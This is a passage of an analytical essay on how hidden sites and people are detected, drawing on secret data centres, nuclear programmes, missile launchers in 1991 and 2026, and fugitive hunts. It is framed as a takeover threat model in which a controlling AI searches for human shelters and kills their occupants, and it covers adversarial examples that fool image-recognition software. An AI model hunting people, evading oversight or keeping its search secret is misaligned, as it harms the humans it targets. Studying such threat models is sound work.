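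Building the cluster is much harder to hide. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and making the pods would require a similar industry. About 60 ships worldwide lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables a cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and observers can use radar satellites to look for any that stop broadcasting. A cable laid before the treaty began might escape attention, although an observer could check archived ship tracks.

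Maintenance would probably expose the site again. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Software can work around many faults, but somebody eventually has to clean a connector or replace a cable, and doing that 35 metres underwater requires a ship.

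Teague and colleagues conclude that a state wanting to cheat would find a disguised industrial building or an underground site easier to use than seabed pods. In a mine, technicians can walk to the machines, and the digging looks like mining. Once running, though, such places might be easier to detect. By the calculation used earlier for the shelter's vents, a 10-megawatt underground data centre would have to blow out about 400 cubic metres of warm air a second. Nearby vibration sensors could also pick up its fans and compressors.

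The same reasoning is fairly encouraging for an underwater refuge, one of the types Baum and colleagues listed. A habitat giving off 100 kilowatts into a patch of water 10 metres wide and 10 metres deep would stay below the 0.3 °C limit in any current faster than a millimetre per second. Its occupants could do their own repairs, but they would still need a specialised yard to build the pressure hull and a ship to put it in place, and both would leave records.

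### How a shelter compares

The reference shelter's heat output of 10 to 100 kilowatts is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the 10-megawatt threshold. At the upper end, it matches the shipping container with no distinctive signature. The container is hard to recognise because it resembles the cooling equipment behind millions of shops and offices, so the comparison is reassuring only where such equipment is common. On an empty mountainside, the same air conditioner might be the only one for 20 kilometres, and an observer could want a closer look without knowing what it was for.

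A shelter also needs nothing as rare as a centrifuge or an AI chip. The reference shelter's 110 tonnes of dry food is about what the world harvests in cereals every one to two seconds, averaged over the year, and nobody tracks such food by serial number. The occupants are the exception, because most governments register people by name and date of birth. An observer who wanted to apply chip accounting to shelters would therefore count people, starting with those whose records suddenly stop.

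A shelter also makes no product that could give it away. Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker describes three suspected sites in Iran where such samples contained man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. A secret data centre trains or runs an AI system, which others may notice when its owner uses it. A shelter's occupants live on stored supplies and leave behind only heat, stale air and waste.

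In other ways, a private shelter is harder to hide than Fordow was. Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea could close roads, guard the site, control the land registry and imprison anyone who talked. They could also spread purchases among government agencies and invent official reasons for them. A private group can do almost none of this, and it has to give true information to authorities that a secret state programme would control.

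The nuclear searchers also needed permission to enter a site, and otherwise had to search from outside. The IAEA can demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but Baker notes that in practice it first needs credible evidence of a violation. Since the 1990s, many states have accepted a second, stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit almost anywhere, but the process is still slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared nuclear activities in 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force. A level-three observer could send a robot to each suspicious place without asking permission.

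An AI in control might not need much proof before attacking a site, either. Israel destroyed Al Kibar about six months after seeing the photographs, while the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude publicly that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The IAEA had to convince governments that could dispute its findings, but an AI in control would not have to convince anyone else. A site can even be attacked before anyone has worked out what it is, as Tarmiya was.

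A hidden site can survive for years after it is found. American bombers did not attack Iran's Fordow plant until June 2025, almost 16 years after its exposure. The mountain above it and the threat of a wider war both discouraged an attack. A shelter under 20 metres of rock would have much less protection and no army to retaliate for it.

A weapons programme can also reach a point where secrecy stops mattering. North Korea had already tested two nuclear devices when it showed Hecker the centrifuges, so revealing them carried less risk and may have strengthened its position. People in a shelter don't gain power by staying hidden longer, and exposure remains just as dangerous for as long as anyone is searching for them.

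## Mobile missile launchers, decoys and the 2026 war with Iran

A mobile missile launcher is a truck, so unlike a nuclear plant, it can drive away. For decades, states have worked on finding these launchers while launcher crews have trained to hide them. The wars of 1991 and 2026 tested both efforts.

### The hunt for Scuds in 1991

During the Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Crews hid the launchers in the desert and usually fired at night. The American-led coalition badly wanted to stop the attacks, partly to keep Israel out of the war. Aircraft patrolled the launch areas every night, and British and American special forces searched on the ground.

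The coalition flew about 1,500 strikes against Iraq's missile forces, but only about 15% were aimed at mobile launchers. The rest hit factories, fixed launch sites and places where a launcher might be hiding, such as road underpasses. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Iraq probably never had that many. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one.

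Aircrews saw 42 missile launches but only eight times located the launcher well enough to drop a weapon. Iraqi crews did much of their preparation under cover and drove off within minutes of firing, rather than following the slow Soviet procedures planners had expected. A launcher also looked much like any other large truck on the aircraft's sensors. United Nations inspectors later said they could not tell some of Iraq's decoys from real launchers at more than about 25 yards.

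The hunt still had an effect. Iraq fired about five missiles a day in the first ten days and one or two a day after that, probably because crews that are hiding have less time to shoot. A fall in launches therefore does not show that the launchers have been destroyed, which became important again in the 2026 war with Iran.

### Why a moving target is hard to catch

Suppose a satellite detects a launch and the launcher drives off at speed v. After a time t, it could be anywhere in a circle of area

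A = π(vt)².

A launcher that can drive in any direction at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, 1,260 after half an hour and 5,000 after an hour. Doubling the delay quadruples the area. A launcher that has to stay on one road is much easier to find, because after ten minutes it is within a stretch of about 13 kilometres.

Koopman's formula for a random search assumed a fixed area. Here the area grows while the search is going on. Naval analysts call this a "flaming datum" problem, after the burning ship that shows where a submarine was when it fired its torpedo. A searcher with sweep width W and speed u covers an area of Wu every hour. In each short interval, its chance of finding the launcher is the area it sweeps divided by the area where the launcher could be. If the search starts after a delay T and never stops, these chances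 add up to

P = 1 − exp(−Wu/(πv²T)).

This example uses the same drone speed as the earlier ones, 72 kilometres an hour, and a sweep width of one kilometre, because a truck is much larger than an air vent. A drone that starts searching ten minutes after the launch has an 8% chance of ever finding the launcher, and ten drones have a 58% chance. If the ten drones start an hour after the launch, their chance falls to 13%. Searching for longer barely helps, because the circle in which the launcher could be grows faster than they can sweep it.

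The formula assumes that the launcher keeps driving. A real crew is more likely to drive for a few minutes and then park under a bridge. The circle then stops growing, and ten drones could sweep 140 square kilometres in about 12 minutes. The crew's safety then depends on whether the drones' sensors can detect a truck under a bridge.

A shelter cannot move, so a clue to its location never goes out of date. A sighting of a mobile launcher is nearly useless after a few hours, but a ten-year-old invoice for a blast door can still lead searchers to the shelter.

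### The counterforce debate

Attacking an enemy's weapons before it can use them is called counterforce. Nuclear states worry about it because a country that could lose its whole arsenal in one attack can't reliably threaten to retaliate. Strategists have therefore argued for years about whether mobile launchers can stay hidden.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think hiding is getting harder. Their 2017 summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, lists three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening it, concealing it and having plenty of weapons. Hardening now protects less because missiles are more accurate. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo, and by 2017 the chance was about 90%. At that rate, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing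 two at each would leave about two if failures are independent.

Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding concealed forces "remains a major challenge", but think drones, radar satellites, ground sensors and faster computers are making it easier. They modelled how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could observe. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, called this analysis impressive but noted that Lieber and Press concede in a footnote that the results don't apply directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China.

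Cold War history gives them some support. Lieber and Press say that for periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine on patrol. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in 2015 that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles much better than most scholars believed. They thought the Scud hunt was a poor guide because the United States had spent years studying how Soviet forces moved and communicated, but had made no such effort in Iraq. Ludvik cautions that today's submarine-hunting abilities are secret, so Cold War successes don't establish how vulnerable submarines are now.

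Fetter and Sankaran (2024) are more doubtful in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*. Over land, satellite cameras have enough daylight and clear sky only about 30% of the time on average. Radar works at night and through cloud, and some radars can also detect moving vehicles because motion shifts the frequency of the echo. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own speed causes a far larger shift. The Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving at only 8 kilometres an hour, but this method can't detect a parked launcher.

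Cost used to be a strong argument against watching everything by radar. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office estimate that 21 large radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Those satellites could have imaged a given area in one-metre detail only 20% to 40% of the time. Modern small radar satellites cost $5 million to $10 million each but cover ground about a hundred times more slowly. Matching the 21 large satellites would therefore take about 2,100 small ones, costing roughly $10 billion to $21 billion. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface.

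The attacker also has to strike before the launcher moves. A long-range ballistic missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and American missiles can't receive a new target in flight. The attacker could instead bomb everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that can use several roads or drive off-road. Because a shelter can't move, the attacker could take a week to decide and would need only one accurate weapon powerful enough to reach it.

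The two sides of this debate are partly discussing different countries. Lieber and Press's model covers a small country with few roads, while Fetter and Sankaran have Russia and China in mind. Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) treats finding mobile missiles as a model for what happens when militaries combine AI, drones, cloud computing, data analytics and other new technologies. In 2026, the United States and Israel used most of these technologies together against Iran.

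### Maven in Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 7 April. The American military used Maven Smart System, software that had replaced several older data-analysis systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describe how it turns scattered data into a strike.

1. **Collect.** Maven takes in satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. In 2024, the version for American forces in the Middle East drew on 179 sources, and the number has grown since.
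2. **Combine.** The software puts everything on one map, so an analyst can compare a radio signal with a drone picture of the same valley.
3. **Detect.** Image-recognition models mark likely targets with yellow boxes, and people check the labels. A language model can search through thousands of these detections for patterns over time. In this war the language model was Anthropic's Claude.
4. **Choose a weapon.** Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and an officer gives the order.
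5. **Check and repeat.** The system reviews damage reports and produces a new list of targets within minutes.

Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, they would have more than 30 times as long to analyse it. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

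These totals include command posts, air defences and factories, many of which had been on maps for years, so the totals are weak evidence of how well hidden things can be found. Maven also "does not see targets on its own", according to The Space Review, and depends on other machines to collect its data.

Combining data also doesn't correct a record that is out of date. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, although it had become a school long before. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was more likely. Outdated records could protect a shelter if they describe the site as harmless, but they could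 also get people in an ordinary cellar killed.

### How the launchers gave themselves away

Iran keeps many of its launchers in "missile cities", networks of tunnels inside mountains. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* describes a launch. The crew loads the missile and enters its flight data underground, which can take an hour, then drives to a launch site. At a prepared site the crew can be ready to fire in ten minutes, but on a roadside it may need another half an hour to steady the truck and redo the calculations. When the missile fires, satellites detect its heat and pass the location to drones and aircraft already overhead.

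Aircraft were already overhead, which removed much of the delay that had saved the Iraqi crews in 1991. Israel had destroyed many of Iran's air defences, so drones could wait above the tunnel entrances and strike launchers as they came out. Israel and the United States also collapsed some entrances, apparently to force the crews to use the few they were watching. One analyst put a crew's life expectancy at days and expected it to fall to hours soon.

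Each outing exposed a launcher again. If each carried a 20% risk of destruction, about a third of launchers would survive five outings. Iran responded by dispersing some launchers to barns, thickets and the undersides of bridges, but the launchers had to be resupplied with missiles, and the supply trucks revealed some of the hiding places. American and Israeli videos show strikes on launchers hidden this way.

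Launches fell quickly. Iran fired as many as 165 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on the first day and seven on the Thursday of the following week. American officials repeatedly cited a 90% drop as a sign of success. As in 1991, though, much of the drop could have come from crews staying underground.

### How many survived

Estimates of Iran's losses changed a great deal over the next few months, mostly in Iran's favour.

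On 5 March, Israel's military said it had struck and disabled more than 300 launchers, according to Dawn's *Israeli military claims to knock out 300 Iranian ballistic missile launchers* (2026). Within days, The Irish Times reported the same number as "destroyed", a stronger claim. Israel Hayom's *IDF estimates over 60% of Iran's missile launchers taken out* (2026) reported that some had been destroyed and others made unusable, with 100 to 200 still active. By mid-March, Israeli officials put the loss at about two thirds. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) noted that this figure had barely changed after another week of intensive bombing.

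In early April, American intelligence concluded that roughly half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israeli officials estimated that 20% to 25% still worked (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*). In May, an American official told the Washington Post that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months*, 2026). A week later, a New York Times report put both figures at about 70% (reprinted in Oman Observer as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, 2026). President Trump had just said that Iran had 18% or 19% of its missiles left.

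Iran can hardly have built hundreds of launchers in a few weeks, so most of the rise probably comes from differences in how Israel and the United States counted launchers trapped underground. Britzky and colleagues explain that Israel left these out of its count of surviving launchers, while the American total may have included them.

Israeli figures from March show how much this matters. The Israeli broadcaster Kan, cited in AFSI's *Dwindling Lifeline*, estimated that Iran had started with about 420 launchers. It also estimated that about 150 of these had been destroyed and another 150 buried or otherwise temporarily put out of action. The Jerusalem Post (2026) gave a starting figure of about 470. The table applies the same losses to both starting figures.

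| What counts as surviving | If Iran began with 420 | If Iran began with 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Only launchers usable at once | 120 (29%) | 170 (36%) |
| Those and the buried ones | 270 (64%) | 320 (68%) |

Counting the buried launchers raises the result by over 30 percentage points, while the uncertain starting figure changes it by only four to seven. The Israeli and American estimates could therefore both be roughly right. Israel needed to know how many launchers could fire the next day, and the United States needed to know how many Iran would have after a long ceasefire.

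Iran also repaired some of the damage. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence* reported in April that many launchers counted as lost could be fixed or dug out, and that Iran might use the ceasefire to do so. By May, according to Oman Observer, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities, including 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Decoys may also account for some of the early claims of destroyed launchers, since the two can look much alike from above when burning. It is unclear how many decoys the attackers hit.

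The number of missiles is even less certain. In November, American intelligence estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500. *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (i24NEWS, 2026) describes this as half of what Iran had before the war, which would put the pre-war total at 3,000 to 5,000. The Washington Post had put that total at about 2,500, in which case Iran would have kept between 60% and all of them. The November total may also include new missiles. *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a Western official who thought Iran had at least 1,700 missiles and might be making 50 more a month. If Iran had 1,750 in May, six months at that rate would bring it to about 2,050, minus any it had fired.

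Officials called the American estimate "low-confidence" because missiles in storage are hard to track, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). The United States had watched a single country for almost nine months with some of the best sensors in the world, and the top of its estimated range was still two thirds higher than the bottom. An observer looking for shelters would have no starting count, so even after finding 50, it could not tell whether it had found nearly all of them or only half.

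### Decoys against machines

Anti-simulation disguises a valuable object as a cheap, common one. It is the reverse of a decoy, which is a cheap object that looks like a valuable one. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet project to put an intercontinental missile inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite picture, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads.

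Anti-simulation is a better way to hide shelters than building decoys. A convincing decoy of a large excavation would have to be a large excavation itself, and few private groups could afford even one extra. A shelter that looks like a farm or a small quarry doesn't need purpose-built decoys, because thousands of real farms and quarries already exist.

Image-recognition software can also be fooled in ways that people can't. An *adversarial example* is a picture with small changes, often invisible to a person, that make a neural network give the wrong answer. The simplest case is a network that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Changing every pixel by a small amount ε, in whichever direction favours the wrong answer, shifts the score by

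ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

where the w's are the weights and n is the number of pixels. With a million pixels, a million tiny shifts can add up to a large one. Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness.

Fetter and Sankaran note that an input designed to fool one neural network often fools others, so a hider doesn't need a copy of the searcher's software. In 2020, researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences against such inputs. They found no single attack that beats every defence, so neither side has a lasting advantage.

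Software can fail without anyone trying to fool it. The US Air Force trained a program to recognise a missile from a slanting angle, then tested it on pictures of several missiles taken from almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. An attacker who trusted such a program might dismiss a hillside that hides a shelter, or might bomb places that a more careful observer would have checked first.

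In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI helps the hider as well as the searcher, because a hider can use it to predict what an enemy's software will conclude from a set of clues and then plan the most misleading ones. AI could then make war more confusing instead of making everything visible. For example, Fetter and Sankaran write that generative AI could produce realistic fake radio transmissions, and that a hider could cheaply deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one.

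The main reply is that an observer can learn from every decoy it checks. Suppose one real site is hidden among 99 decoys. An observer that checks the sites in random order needs about 50 checks on average to find the real one. Suppose the first ten checks reveal a flaw shared by 90% of the decoys, such as a vent that blows warm but unusually dry air because nobody is breathing inside. The observer can dismiss most of the remaining decoys from a distance, and the average falls to about 15 checks.

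How much this helps depends on how long the search lasts. In 1991, the Patriot missile-defence system failed at first because Iraq's missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused its software. Engineers had to make 11 modifications before it worked against them. Fetter and Sankaran point out that nobody would have time for such changes in a nuclear war, and that states may keep their best tricks out of peacetime exercises so the enemy can't learn from them. Geist's argument is therefore strongest for a short war. An AI might search for shelters for years, and the people inside could not easily replace a decoy design once the AI had learned to recognise it.

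Decoys also have to work against every sensor and record the observer uses. A painted pattern that works against a camera doesn't change a gravimeter reading or a purchase record. Unless there were millions of decoys, they would only delay a level-three observer's robots.

### Silent but unable to move

A launcher has to fire to be useful, and firing immediately reveals it to satellites. A shelter can protect its occupants for years without doing anything as visible, so the Iranian launchers that came out to fire were in much more danger than a closed shelter would be. The supply trucks are a closer comparison, because a shelter that needs deliveries would have the same problem. The reference shelter avoids it by storing all its food in advance.

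The launchers' high survival rate is weaker evidence for concealment than it first appears, because the attackers knew where many of the tunnel bases were before the war began. Those bases relied on rock for protection, as the enrichment plant at Fordow did. According to Oman Observer, American commanders often sealed the entrances instead of destroying the bases because they had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia. Iran then reopened the tunnels. The launchers in barns and under bridges are a better test of concealment, but the published estimates don't separate them from those underground.

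The attackers in Iran were also level-one observers, with thousands of other targets, a limited supply of weapons and political reasons to stop after less than six weeks. A level-two observer would have the same stock of bombs but might have fewer other uses for them.

Losing many sites is less of a disaster for a country, or for humanity, than for the people inside them. Iran could keep threatening its neighbours with a fraction of its launchers, and a single surviving shelter of 100 people would meet Hanson's minimum for recovery. If 50 shelters each had an independent 5% chance of escaping detection, there would be a 92% chance that at least one escaped. But a shared supplier or a published design could expose many at once, and then having 50 would help much less.

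Sealing the entrances would also be far more dangerous for a shelter than for a missile base. Britzky and colleagues report that the attackers bombed the bulldozers Iran was using to dig out its tunnels, but Iran had enough people and machines outside to reopen most of the tunnels. A hidden group would probably have nobody outside to help, and it would run short of breathable air long before food. If an observer blocked the reference shelter's vents and the occupants had no way to absorb carbon dioxide, the carbon dioxide level would rise by about 0.4 percentage points a day and reach a dangerous 5% in less than two weeks.

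## How fugitives, insurgents and people in hiding were found

States have spent years hunting people as well as missile launchers. The hunts for people are a better test of what exposes a group that has to eat, stay healthy and keep its members quiet. The table compares nine cases, which differ greatly in how hard anyone was looking.

| Who hid | People | How long | Contact with outsiders | How it ended |
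|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad | up to 27 | nearly 6 years | two brothers ran errands and carried messages | CIA followed a courier |
| Saddam Hussein | 1, plus helpers | 8 months | relatives and couriers | a captured aide named the farm |
| Lithuanian partisans | a few per bunker | up to 9 years | farmers, couriers | informers, agents, searches |
| Yahya Sinwar in Gaza | a small guard | 1 year | couriers, at first phones | a patrol met him above ground |
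| Last living hostages in Gaza | 20 | 2 years | their guards | Hamas released them |
| Anne Frank's group, Amsterdam | 8 | 2 years | office staff brought food | police raid, cause disputed |
| Hiroo Onoda, Philippines | 4, later 1 | 29 years | raids on farms | a traveller went looking for him |
| Lykov family, Siberia | up to 6 | 42 years | little | a pilot saw their garden |
| Christopher Knight, Maine | 1 | 27 years | about 1,000 burglaries | an alarm in a kitchen |

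### Bin Laden's courier

Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, evaded American forces for more than nine years after the attacks of September 2001. He spent nearly six of those years in one house in Abbottabad, a Pakistani garrison town, where American commandos killed him in May 2011.

The CIA found bin Laden's house by following a courier. Officials said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, held just after the raid, that prisoners had given the nickname of the courier, a man bin Laden trusted. The CIA learned his real name in about 2007, and two years later it knew roughly where in Pakistan he and his brother operated. Officials overheard him on a phone in mid-2010, which let them locate his home, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bin Laden tape, photos release weighed by US*. The brothers' caution had slowed the search, but one official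 said it also "reinforced our belief that we were on the right track".

The house seemed extraordinary once analysts looked at it. It was about eight times as large as its neighbours and worth about $1 million, yet it had no telephone or internet connection. The walls were up to 5.5 metres high, and the residents burned their rubbish instead of putting it out for collection.

All this had been visible for years. *Leaked Pakistan report faults government for failing to find Bin Laden* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) quotes a Pakistani commission's complaint that the country's own agencies had noticed nothing, although the CIA had quickly recognised the house as a likely hiding place. The comparison is a little unfair, because the CIA had followed a suspect to the house, whereas the Pakistani police would have had to pick it out from millions.

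Hashim, in *Bin Laden raid reveals 'state failure'*, lists other signs that officials missed. The buyer of the land used a fake identity card, and nobody paid property tax for six years. The house also had several electricity and gas meters, apparently to disguise how many people lived there. Most of these signs were weak evidence because they were common in Pakistan. Fewer than 10% of Pakistanis paid taxes (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). If 90% of innocent owners also paid no property tax, the unpaid tax multiplied the odds that the house was a hideout by at most about 1.1.

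A more revealing clue was that a government survey listed the house as uninhabited, although it had four working electricity meters. A level-two observer could have searched the whole country for such mismatches between survey and meter records without capturing any prisoners. If one home in 10,000 had a similar mismatch, a country with 27 million homes would produce 2,700 false alarms, few enough to check one by one against satellite pictures and telephone records.

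Bin Laden's precautions against sensors seem to have worked. According to Time's *Pakistan's bin Laden Report*, he often wore a cowboy hat when he moved about the compound to avoid being recognised from the air. But the courier's young daughter recognised him on television as the "Poor Uncle" who lived upstairs.

The CIA and Senate investigators disagreed about how much brutal interrogation had contributed to the search for bin Laden. The Commercial Dispatch reported that, according to the Senate investigators, the prisoner Hassan Ghul gave the most accurate account of the courier before the CIA brutally interrogated him. Ghul also guessed correctly that bin Laden kept only one or two helpers and that the courier probably saw to all his needs. Having so few helpers limits how many people can talk, but a single helper can still lead searchers to the house.

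### Saddam Hussein's relatives and bodyguards

After American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, Saddam Hussein spent months moving among 20 or 30 ordinary-looking safe houses, and messengers brought him news by word of mouth, according to *As a Fugitive, Hussein Stayed Close to Home* (Burns and Schmitt, 2003).

American forces hunting Saddam Hussein first went after the senior officials of his government. They caught several but got no closer to him. The U.S. Army's *Operation RED DAWN nets Saddam Hussein* (2013) describes how analysts then turned to five families who had known him since his youth. They drew diagrams of who was related to whom and who worked for whom, and each arrest gave them more names to add.

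DIA's *Our Place in History* (2013) credits much of the progress in the search for Saddam Hussein to an army interrogator, Eric Maddox, who conducted about 300 interrogations and concentrated on people such as drivers, cooks and bodyguards. On 1 December, a former driver identified Muhammad Ibrahim as Saddam's right-hand man. Interrogators questioned about 40 of Ibrahim's relatives, and soldiers caught Ibrahim in Baghdad on 12 December. The next morning he told Maddox about a farm near Tikrit. An officer quoted in Deseret News' *Family ties led to capture* (2003) counted the informant among the 20 people Saddam trusted most.

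Even after the search had narrowed from the whole country to a farm, soldiers who searched two farmhouses by eye that evening did not find Saddam. Two informants had to show them the spot, where a cover concealed a hole in the ground.

The United States had offered $25 million for information, but NBC News' *U.S. shifted focus, got a vital clue* reported that the decisive lead came from an interrogation. The reward did less to overcome loyalty than capture did. An AI in control might not need to question anyone about the family tree, since phone records, photographs and civil registers would contain most of it.

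### Partisan bunkers after 1944

When the Soviet army returned to the Baltic states and western Ukraine in 1944, tens of thousands of people took up arms against it or hid to avoid conscription and arrest. Many of them lived underground. *Investigating Bunkers* (Petrauskas and Ivanovaitė, 2019) describes thousands of Lithuanian bunkers and hideouts in forests, under farm buildings, and even in wells and cemeteries.

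A common type of bunker was 2 metres by 3 and about 1.5 metres high. The reference shelter has more than 1,100 times its volume of about 9 cubic metres. A few people with spades could dig such a bunker and scatter the soil by hand. But it could not hold years' worth of food, and its occupants depended on farmers and couriers.

According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *War after War* (2022), the Soviet security forces' early operations against partisans involved over 20,000 soldiers at a time, supported by aerial reconnaissance. Later the security forces relied more on ambushes, informers, and teams of agents who posed as partisans. They also displayed dead partisans in village squares, where relatives could give themselves away by weeping.

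Informers could expose even people whose job was to catch informers. *Gender and Policing in Soviet West Ukraine, 1944-1948* (Burds, 2001) recounts how informers led a Soviet unit to the hideout of "Mykhailo", the head of the Ukrainian underground's security service, on 21 January 1947. In March 1950, Soviet police found the Ukrainian commander Roman Shukhevych after arresting one of his couriers. She gave nothing away under interrogation, but she entrusted a note to a cellmate who was an informer.

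Winter was especially dangerous because every visitor to a bunker left footprints in the snow. Some Ukrainian groups stocked their bunkers in autumn, went in before the first snow and stayed until it melted. This was the partisans' closest equivalent to a sealed shelter. It left no tracks in the snow, but the villagers who had supplied the food still knew whom they had fed and sometimes where. The Soviet army responded by stationing troops in villages over the winter. Searchers also pushed long metal rods into the ground to feel for hollow places, a method that can find a roof under a metre of soil but not one under 20 metres of rock.

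### Gaza from 2023 to 2025

Gaza covers about 365 square kilometres. The drone in the earlier search example could sweep an area that size in about 51 hours, and Israel had many drones there for two years. Israel also had informers, ground troops, control of the borders, and decades of files on the people it was looking for.

In October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers used an AI audio tool to work out roughly where a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, was making his calls. An air strike killed him and, by one count, more than 125 civilians. In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that software called Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that about 90% of the labels in a checked sample were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to decide who was a militant.

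Even so, Israel found few hostages alive. Associated Press' *A look at the hostages left in Gaza, by the numbers* (2025) gives these totals for November 2025:

| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Hamas attackers took on 7 October 2023 | 251 |
| Came out alive under agreements | 160 |
| Israeli forces rescued alive | 8 |
| Israeli forces recovered dead | 51 |

The totals for people who came out of Gaza also include a few hostages taken before the attack. Agreements freed 20 living people for every one that soldiers rescued, but soldiers also recovered 51 bodies, so the search found more people than that ratio suggests. The last living hostages came out on 13 October 2025, 737 days after the attack (Michigan Public, 2025). Hamas held another man, Avera Mengistu, for over ten years before releasing him in February 2025, according to Ynet.

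Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader who had planned the attack, stayed hidden for just over a year. Deccan Herald's *Israel's hunt for the elusive leader of Hamas* describes the special units that Israel and the CIA set up to find him. At first he used phones on a network that reached into the tunnels. American and Israeli agencies monitored some of the calls but could not locate him. Israel's defence minister argued for letting fuel into Gaza to keep the phone network running so that the eavesdropping could continue.

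Sinwar later gave up electronic communication and relied on couriers. The United States supplied ground-penetrating radar, which helped analysts map the hundreds of miles of tunnels when they combined it with captured documents and prisoners' accounts. In late January 2024, Israeli commandos raided a bunker under Khan Younis that Sinwar had left days before. Ilnai (2025), in *Tunnel networks, intelligence failures, and military precision*, reports that he had escaped disguised as a woman and that the coffee was still hot, which suggests he had left more recently than that.

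The search produced no new leads until August. Then, according to The New York Times' *Hamas chief Yahya Sinwar's final moments*, Israeli officers noticed people with covered faces, apparently under guard, in the Tel al-Sultan district of Rafah. On 31 August, soldiers found the bodies of six hostages in a tunnel there. Urine from the same tunnels contained Sinwar's DNA, which Israel could identify using genetic data from his years in prison. Israel increased its patrols, and on 16 October soldiers from a training brigade saw three men moving from house to house. The soldiers killed all three in the fighting that followed and realised only the next day that one was Sinwar.

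Accounts differ on how much of this was luck. The army's spokesman said his forces "didn't know he was there", according to BBC's *How Israel found and killed Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar*. The Jewish Chronicle's *The truth about the elimination of October 7 mastermind Yahya Sinwar* argues that a sustained operation had forced him out of the tunnels, and Fortune (2024) reports that the military also believed this. Both accounts can be true, since the soldiers met him by chance while on patrols prompted by the earlier clues, and enough patrols in a small district make such a meeting likely.

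### Limits that would not bind an AI

The hostages restricted what Israel could do. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported in February that the Israeli military believed it knew roughly where Sinwar was, but that he had surrounded himself with hostages to deter an attack. The army pumped thick, non-toxic gas into some tunnels to drive fighters out, but only where it thought there were no hostages. An AI trying to kill everyone underground would have no reason to avoid harming hostages.

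Tunnels were also dangerous to enter. After killing Sinwar, the soldiers waited until daylight to inspect the building because Hamas often left booby traps. A level-three observer could lose a thousand robots to traps and send more. Rock would block the robots' radio links, but they could trail a cable or work without instructions.

Israeli officials also told reporters that Sinwar was under Khan Younis, and Israeli intelligence concluded that he had fled because of those reports. An AI could avoid this by keeping its search entirely secret.

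These limits shouldn't be exaggerated, because Israel was willing to cause enormous harm. The war had killed at least 67,869 Palestinians by October 2025, according to Michigan Public. ABC News reported that 274 Palestinians were killed during a single raid that freed four hostages, according to Gaza's Health Ministry.

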